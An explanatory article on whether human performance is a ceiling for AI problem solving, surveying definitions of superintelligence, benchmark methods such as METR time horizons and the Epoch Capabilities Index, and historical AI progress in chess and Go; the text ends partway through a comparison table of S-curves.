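# Are humans a ceiling for AI problem solving? Forecasts of superhuman reasoning and the arguments behind them

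## What does it mean to say that humans are a ceiling?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or exceed people at many kinds of difficult problem, and they have begun to answer questions that no person had answered. Forecasters disagree about what comes next. Some treat humans as a ceiling. They think that people, especially those with good tools, already solve problems almost as well as anything could, so AI will have little room to improve once it matches them. Others see human ability as an arbitrary point on a long scale. The disagreement is hard to state clearly, because neither "human level" nor "ceiling" has one agreed meaning.

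### Open-ended problems and test questions

The dispute is mostly about open-ended problems, such as research questions and long engineering projects, which have no known solution method and often no answer key. Exam questions, even very hard ones, have known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge from dozens of academic subjects. Each has an unambiguous answer that a computer can check and that somebody knew before any AI system saw the question.

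One comparison is the planar unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can lie exactly distance 1 apart? Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid whose count grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For nearly eighty years nobody could prove or refute this. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved it: for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction came from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to bear on the question. The maximum number of pairs was still not settled, because the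 best upper bound was about *n*^(4/3), far above *n*^1.014.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Because nobody can tell a solver in advance where to look or what a finished answer would look like, they write, the solver must also pick a productive direction, decide what evidence would complete the argument, and notice when a plausible derivation misses a case. The best model they tested solved about 14% of the problems, according to four AI judges.

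Another reason to study the ceiling question with open-ended problems is that closed tests limit what can be measured. Scores stop at 100%, and people wrote the answer key, so a perfect score cannot show how far beyond those people a system could go. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) argues for using open problems on the grounds that success directly measures whether AI can push a field forward. The drawback is that graders have no known answer to mark against.

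### Which humans, with what in their hands?

"Human level" could refer to the median adult, the best living expert or an organisation with thousands of staff. Any of these might work with a library, a laptop or an AI assistant, for an afternoon or a decade. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reviewed nine well-known definitions of human-level AI and found that a popular one left open both "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scheme uses percentiles. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system reaches the 90th. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of such definitions, judges that the link between percentiles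 and levels needs to be specified further.

A small contest shows how much depends on the choice. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems with known answers. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the questions, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now long out of date, solved 22%. But the human score rises to 35% if a question counts as solved when any team solved it.

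So the same results put the AI above humans or well below them, depending on who counts as "humans". Epoch AI thought the 19% figure somewhat harsh on humans, because no team had an expert in every field, and the 35% figure too generous, because it gave people eight attempts at a question and the model only one. Epoch AI also considered it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

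Human scores also depend on which tools people may use, and test designers make opposite choices about this. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of short puzzles meant to be easy for people, the human participants had pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, with no search, calculator or AI. They answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly, and 90.8% of the 136 kept for the final test. The second figure is slightly inflated because the designers had removed every question that fewer than three of four participants got right. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), each task is to build a working AI agent for a business user. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and an AI coding assistant, so the human scores already include help from AI.

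*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, falls somewhere in the middle. Its 24 human experts had the same AI coder as the systems under test, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand. The human score for a task is the score of the best attempt by any expert.

All of these choices are reasonable. Testing people with pen and paper isolates what they can do unaided, while giving them an AI assistant is closer to how people now work. But a score from one setting should not be used as evidence about the other, which is an easy mistake to make in the ceiling debate because its strongest claims concern people *with* tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, sensibly requires developers who publish a human baseline, meaning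 the measured score of people on a test, to state at least how long those people had and what resources they could use. Similarly, "superhuman" is a definite claim only when it means better than the best people at a task under stated conditions of time and tools.

### AGI and ASI

Forecasts usually use two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well above that. Writers define both differently. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) criticizes the constantly shifting criteria for AGI and instead uses a score over ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10%, taken from a psychological theory of human cognition. *Future progress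 in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's tentative 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. That definition does not specify whether those humans work alone or together.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026), specifies which humans each level of AI is compared with. An AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is the "Competent" level applied broadly. Because current models are already far better than people at some things and worse at others, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start. An ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the entire population could achieve, whether through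 its single best member or through a team of the ideal size. AlphaGo does not qualify because it surpassed human players only at the board game Go. A system that only matched individual experts across the board would fall between AGI and ASI, though they concede that one could reasonably call it a form of superintelligence too.

The boundaries of human level can be loose if intelligence is a continuum. The Legg–Hutter score formalises this view as an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can compute this score, but it has a maximum, which belongs to an idealised agent called AIXI, so one can ask how far below that maximum human level lies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) instead describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities, shaped by constraints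 and selective pressures, and finds no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point for progress. If that is right, AI might meet a limit near human performance on some tasks and exceed human performance on others.

### Why the comparison stops at 2010

Tools complicate any definition of superhuman ability that is relative to people. Better technology, textbooks and schooling let people do more, so the human standard keeps rising. If every tool counts, the standard becomes unbeatable, because people given any task could in principle first invent a superintelligence and then have it do the task. Humans would then equal a superintelligence by definition, and no machine could qualify as superhuman.

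Genewein and colleagues use a fixed benchmark, an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform it, and do so perhaps ten times faster or more. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 working years, and the ASI would have to do better within about one calendar year. Because of the 2010 cut-off, the experts have no modern AI, and Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

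They considered and rejected another definition, under which ASI arrives when a system alone performs virtually as well as the same system working with a large group of humans. This "human obsolescence" test sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, if people can use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also worried that it would mislead, because even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, somebody would still have to put the system to uses that humans find worthwhile.

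The 2010 rule defines the term, but no one can test it directly, because that would mean assembling twenty thousand experts, taking away sixteen years of technology and waiting a decade for the result. The paper that proposes the rule says that benchmarks built on this definition would be completely impractical. A system could also beat the experts of 2010 by a wide margin while adding little to what the experts of 2026 can do with their own AI tools. Anyone who says that people with tools are near the ceiling therefore has to specify which tools they mean and from what year.

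### Three different limits

People who expect AI to stop near human level give different reasons, which are often confused with one another. Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The *efficiency limit* is the claim that people already learn and reason at close to the best possible rate. It would be true if an ideal reasoner with the same evidence and tools could draw only slightly more from them than a good human does. AI might then still be faster, cheaper and more numerous than people, but it would not get much more out of each observation. The AI researcher François Chollet defends a version of this claim.

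The *training limit* is the claim that a system trained on human work cannot go far beyond it. This would be true if such training could only teach a system to recombine what people have already thought. The "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, for example, holds that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. The training limit would apply only to this method of building AI. Even if it held, human minds could be far from the best possible, and a system that learned in some other way might far surpass them.

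The *task limit* is the claim that a task, or the world, leaves little room above good human performance. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw, so no intelligence can do better against a competent opponent. Similarly, no intelligence can predict the toss of a fair coin better than a human can. Where this limit holds, superhuman intelligence would help little on that task, but we couldn't infer from this how the same system would do on others.

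Each limit implies different prospects for further improvement. Suppose that AI forecasters of world events caught up with the best human forecasters and then stopped improving. If the task limit were the cause, no change to the AI would help, because the remaining uncertainty would lie in the events. If the training limit were the cause, a system that learned from outcomes instead of human writing might surpass the best humans. If the efficiency limit were the cause, a new method of learning would help little, but extra information would still help both people and machines.

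### Ceiling or plateau?

A ceiling is a permanent limit that no amount of money, computing power or ingenuity can get a system past. A plateau is a period of little or no progress that ends when its cause goes away. The efficiency limit would be a ceiling if it held, and so would the task limit for as long as the task stayed the same. The training limit would produce a plateau, which might last for decades if nobody found another way to train systems.

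Genewein and colleagues distinguish obstacles that would halt progress for years from frictions that would only slow it. Their candidates include a shortage of good training data, the rising cost of computing, and the difficulty of evaluating systems that outperform their evaluators. They also list deliberate slowdown through regulation or public backlash, which could keep AI at roughly human level without showing that better AI is impossible. For most of these, they take no position on whether the obstacle will last. But they think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted. They allow that a single system might stall there while groups continued to improve.

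A flat stretch on a chart of AI scores looks the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the suspected cause by supplying more data or computing power, training in a different way, or setting a harder test. If scores rise again, the flat stretch was a plateau. If they stay flat, a ceiling becomes more believable, though there may always be a cause that nobody has thought to change.

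## How is AI's approach to human-level problem solving measured?

Problem solving has no natural unit, so researchers measure AI progress against human performance, using either the time a person needs for a task or the share of questions that people answer correctly. These measures worked well while AI systems were far below the people they were compared with. By the end of 2026, the best systems had reached the top of several scales, and researchers were building new ones with longer tasks, harder questions or no answer key.

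### Time horizons

The best-known of these scales comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring an AI system's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

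The measurement starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. People who fail do not count towards it. They come to the task cold, as a new hire would, so somebody who already knew the project would probably be faster. Then an AI agent tries each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

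P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose that *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 0.6. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponential term is exp(1.2), or about 3.3, and the chance of success is 1/4.3, or about 23%. The model has an 80% chance of completing a task 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% reduces its horizon from 8 hours to about 1.6 hours.

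The curve also hides differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes by METR's original estimate. On tasks of roughly that length, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks suit the model.

### What the horizons read

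METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new suite, GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours.

The measured pace depends on the starting date. The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17, so forecasts that extend the trend depend heavily on which rate they use. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much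 too conservative.

By then the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20, 2026. It presented results for public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

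### How far to trust them

The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how quickly they double. Counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

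In its own review of the statistics, published in March, METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. Few tasks are very long, and people had completed timed runs on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR calculates that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

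Oddly, strictly better performance can lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on every task under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

A few tasks can also shift a model's measured time horizon. Excluding the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from removing four research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these four tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

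Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend for those years probably overstates their progress. But the horizon kept growing in the harder range, rising about twelvefold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

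Time horizons vary with the task set. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a separate machine-learning benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. The doubling time is 4.8 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. It would be wrong to quote any of these figures as a model's overall horizon, and METR itself expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

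### FrontierMath Tier 4 and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, the benchmark whose problems the student and expert teams at MIT attempted. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months after launching it.

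Tier 4 scores have to level off from here, however much the models improve. The same S-shaped curve that METR uses shows how quickly scores become less informative near the top. If one unit of ability takes a model from 50% to 73% on a test, the same gain takes a model from 5% to about 12%, but from 97.6% to only 99.1%. That last gain is perhaps one problem on a short test, and a single faulty question could hide it. The levelling off comes from the test's maximum score, so it isn't evidence of a limit on mathematical ability.

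Test designers can respond with harder questions or with unsolved ones, and Epoch AI now also keeps a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another response is to join many tests, so that a new one takes over as an old one saturates. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets one number for capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is then

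score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no test in common. They can still share a scale if other models took both the older model's tests and the newer one's, much as two runners who never met can be ranked through opponents they both raced. Genewein and colleagues consider this "benchmark stitching" a sound basis for extrapolation.

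Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its November 11 newsletter. The previous best was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months.

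It is hard to say what a point means in any other sense. The formula uses only differences between *C* and *D*, so the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, and no particular score marks human level. The index also depends on which tests go into it. If nearly all of them have answers that a program can check, a high score shows ability on checkable problems.

The index also cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that questions of this kind need an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI has that property. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For example, METR's chart shows exponential growth, while the ECI shows something closer to a straight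 line over the same years. Neither is wrong, because they plot different quantities.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, who defends the efficiency limit, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure a different ability, learning a new skill from very little evidence. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge, so a system cannot solve many of them just by having read more than people have.

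To set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the organisers tested more than 400 members of the public in person. They kept puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so a "human panel" scores 100%. The average participant scored about 60%. A system that scored 80% would be well above the average participant but well below the panel.

Saturation has affected ARC-AGI too. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original version using a very large amount of computing, and the harder second version followed within months. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trying things. The scoring takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. This is closer to what the efficiency limit is about, because a player who finishes a game in fewer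 moves has learned more from each one.

### Research tasks and the clock

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, consists of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. Results are better or worse rather than right or wrong. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave AI agents the same tasks.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The AI systems of 2024 made fast progress at first and then stalled, while people kept learning about the problem.

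Those results are now out of date. METR's time horizon suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, scored as pass or fail. Opus 4.5 fell short on four of them, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, scored 100% on three of those four and 86% on the other.

Newer tests are also open-ended. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release, to be a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that keeps the task the same and changes the AI assistant. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly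 assigned them Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Because the pilot compares two assistants, it doesn't measure how well people do alone, but the method can still work after AI has surpassed them.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Most of these tests share a bias because they only include problems that a program can mark. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and also works best when a computer can check them. The tests may therefore favour the same skills that the training improves.

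METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, and the models fell short of human performance. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America via MIT Technology Review, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on the ECI, on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

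*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the widest gap, comparing METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

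The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam inferred the METR side from ECI scores, and the 80% horizon is sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. Naam also discusses the objection that nobody could fulfil some of the real requests as stated, which may be true. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely, and it fits METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automated tests score it. The gap suggests that AI in late 2026 was above expert level on some clean tasks and below it on much ordinary work, though being below people at a task now is not evidence that AI will stay there.

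### Above the human level

Measuring a time horizon requires a person who can finish the task. No person had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture before an AI model did, so that task has no human completion time. METR's method leaves out failed attempts, so the years that mathematicians spent on the conjecture without resolving it would not count.

The formula also relies on AI failing more often at tasks that take people longer. As systems improve, that link may weaken, which would shrink *b* towards zero and make the formula unreliable. For a model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is about 13 hours if *b* is 0.6, about 2,000 hours (one working year) if *b* is 0.2, and roughly two billion years if *b* is 0.05. The model's success rate on one-hour tasks is the same in all three cases, and the horizons differ because the formula extends a nearly flat line far past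 the data.

People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. Once an AI system's rate falls no faster than theirs, it may keep its lead over them at every length, in which case a horizon defined by comparison with people has no upper limit. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, includes the argument that the AI slope had basically caught up with the human one by Claude 4.5. The figure in its title, about 840,000 years, should not be read as a forecast of what the model can do.

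Scores in physical units avoid some of this. A script's runtime in seconds can be measured without a human comparison, so researchers can keep recording improvements after AI has outperformed every person. But nobody knows the shortest possible runtime for most such tasks. If the improvements stop, researchers cannot tell from the runtime alone whether the AI has reached its limit or the script cannot run any faster.

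## Does progress slow down when AI reaches the human range?

AI progress should slow down as systems approach the best human problem solvers if those people are close to the best possible, but it should continue at about the same speed if human ability is an arbitrary point on a long scale. Machines have already passed through the human range in several games and on a few tests, so these predictions can be checked against past results. How to interpret those results depends on how far apart the least and most able people are.

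### Two pictures of the scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, judging by number of neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution involved. He thinks people wrongly imagine the four at roughly equal steps on a scale. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then get from average person to Einstein in a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

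The blogger Scott Alexander found this argument convincing, and the history of Go seemed to support it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start. Six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. But Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that collects historical data on AI progress, found that in many fields computers had taken decades to get from mediocre human play to the best. Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data.

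Grace's own explanation is that every generation adds harmful mutations, which leave some brains working less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't show the machine was easy to design or improve. So people could differ a lot in ability even though their brains are nearly identical. Alexander thinks this explains why people differ, but not why machines take so long to cross the range of human ability, which looks tiny next to the gap between mice and people.

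Human skill at chess may vary so widely because chess is an unnatural use of the brain. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that is locked so that it only runs Minecraft, whose owner has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. On this account, a bad chess player uses almost none of the brain's power and plays about as badly as possible, while a master has found a way to use much more of it, so the human range would cover most of the possible range. Driving is a problem for this explanation, because brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

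A machine may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person but copes badly with ice, so its average performance can stay within the human range for years. Alexander accepts this but is surprised that the average falls there so often. One of the essay's commenters explains this well by pointing out that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. Nobody holds them for long multiplication. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025). A list of famous contests will therefore overrepresent tasks on which machines took a long time to cross the human range.

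The remaining possibility is that the human range is wide, though Alexander ends the essay unsure. He imagines a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the least able people 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years and Einstein 45 years later, and it would spend more than 37 of those years inside the human range. The evidence for such a scale is thin. One measure of brain size relative to body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The larger jump is from mouse to chimpanzee by ratio, but from chimpanzee to human by subtraction. AI would need a long time to cross a wide human range, but evolution crossed it quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up.

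None of these explanations involves a limit at the top of the human range. A wide range would make progress slow throughout, whereas a ceiling would make it slow near the level of the best people and stop it soon after. We can therefore distinguish them by checking whether the pace changed near the top.

### Chess

Chess has the best data because players have ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. The expected score is about 64% with a lead of 100 points and about 91% with a lead of 400.

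AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. It counts from 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about 800, a beginner's rating, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts does not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, as the end date because winning one match does not show that the machine was stronger overall.

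The same list had its best program at 3558 in July 2020, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* adds a rating of 1631 for the leading program of 1984. Together these give the pace before and after the human level:

| Period | Best program's rating | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |

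After passing the best humans, chess programs improved slightly more slowly than in the previous two decades, but faster than their average of 43 rating points a year across the whole human range. A player with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, the highest any person had reached by 2020, could expect to score about 2% against the best program of that year. If human masters had been near the limit of chess, the programs' ratings would have levelled off around 2900.

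The early part of this record is weak. AI Impacts took the 1957 rating from a chart that gives no source, and comparing the two kinds of rating assumes that the Swedish list and the human list use the same scale. The programs also ran on newer hardware over time, so the gains come from faster chips as well as better ideas. These problems mostly affect the estimate of how long programs took to cross the human range, and they do not hide a stop at the human level.

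AI Impacts also found almost no delay between the first complete chess program and beginner-level play. This fits Alexander's suggestion that the worst human players are close to the bottom of the scale.

### Go, draughts and image recognition

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go programs reached beginner level (about 30 kyu) by 1987 at the latest and surpassed every human player in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years. Programs were still improving in 2020, when the record ends.

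Progress in Go was much less even than in chess. Programs improved gradually for decades, and then AlphaGo, which used neural networks, passed the whole professional range in a couple of years. Progress was fastest in this last stretch because the method changed, whereas it should have been slowest there if human experts were close to a limit.

English draughts has a known limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no program can do better than a draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The best human players were close to this limit, having drawn most of their games against each other for decades. The limit comes from the rules of draughts, which is a much smaller game than chess or Go.

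Computers crossed the human range faster in image recognition than in chess. AI Impacts (2020) found that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

### Crossings in 2025 and 2026

The best recent data come from METR's software and research tasks. In 2024, human experts with enough time still beat the best AI agents on the RE-Bench research tasks, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was passing nearly every attempt at four of them. The two results use different scoring, so they don't show exactly when AI passed the experts, but they suggest that it crossed the human range on these tasks in less than two years. METR's suite also had 19 software tasks that people would need more than eight hours to finish. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and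 four reliably.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* tries to measure directly the point at which AI overtakes people. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so its author looked for the task length at which an AI system's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The author expected AI to be as reliable as people on tasks of any length by about 2026 or 2027.

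Much of this apparent sharp speed-up near human level arises because a modest improvement in AI can greatly increase the task length at which it falls behind people. Suppose an AI system is ahead of people by one unit (in log-odds of success) on one-minute tasks and loses 0.2 of a unit each time the task length doubles. It falls behind people after five doublings, at 32 minutes. If it improves so that it loses only 0.1 per doubling, it falls behind after ten doublings, at about 17 hours, which is 32 times as long. The 1.9-month figure is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up, though it counts against a slowdown at the level of METR's testers.

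A program can score all of these tasks. AI had not yet reached human level on the judgement tasks in METR's November update, so we don't know whether progress on them will slow when it does.

### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential at first

Machines have passed people at particular tasks, but this does not rule out a plateau in AI progress generally. Many people expect one, arguing that nothing grows exponentially forever. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then flattens out. Predicting the limit from the shape of the curve so far would be useful.

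The table compares two quantities that both start at 1: *e*^*t*, which grows without limit, and 100/(1 + 99*e*^(−*t*)), an S-curve that never exceeds 100. The table also includes an S-curve with a limit of 1,000.

| *t* | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
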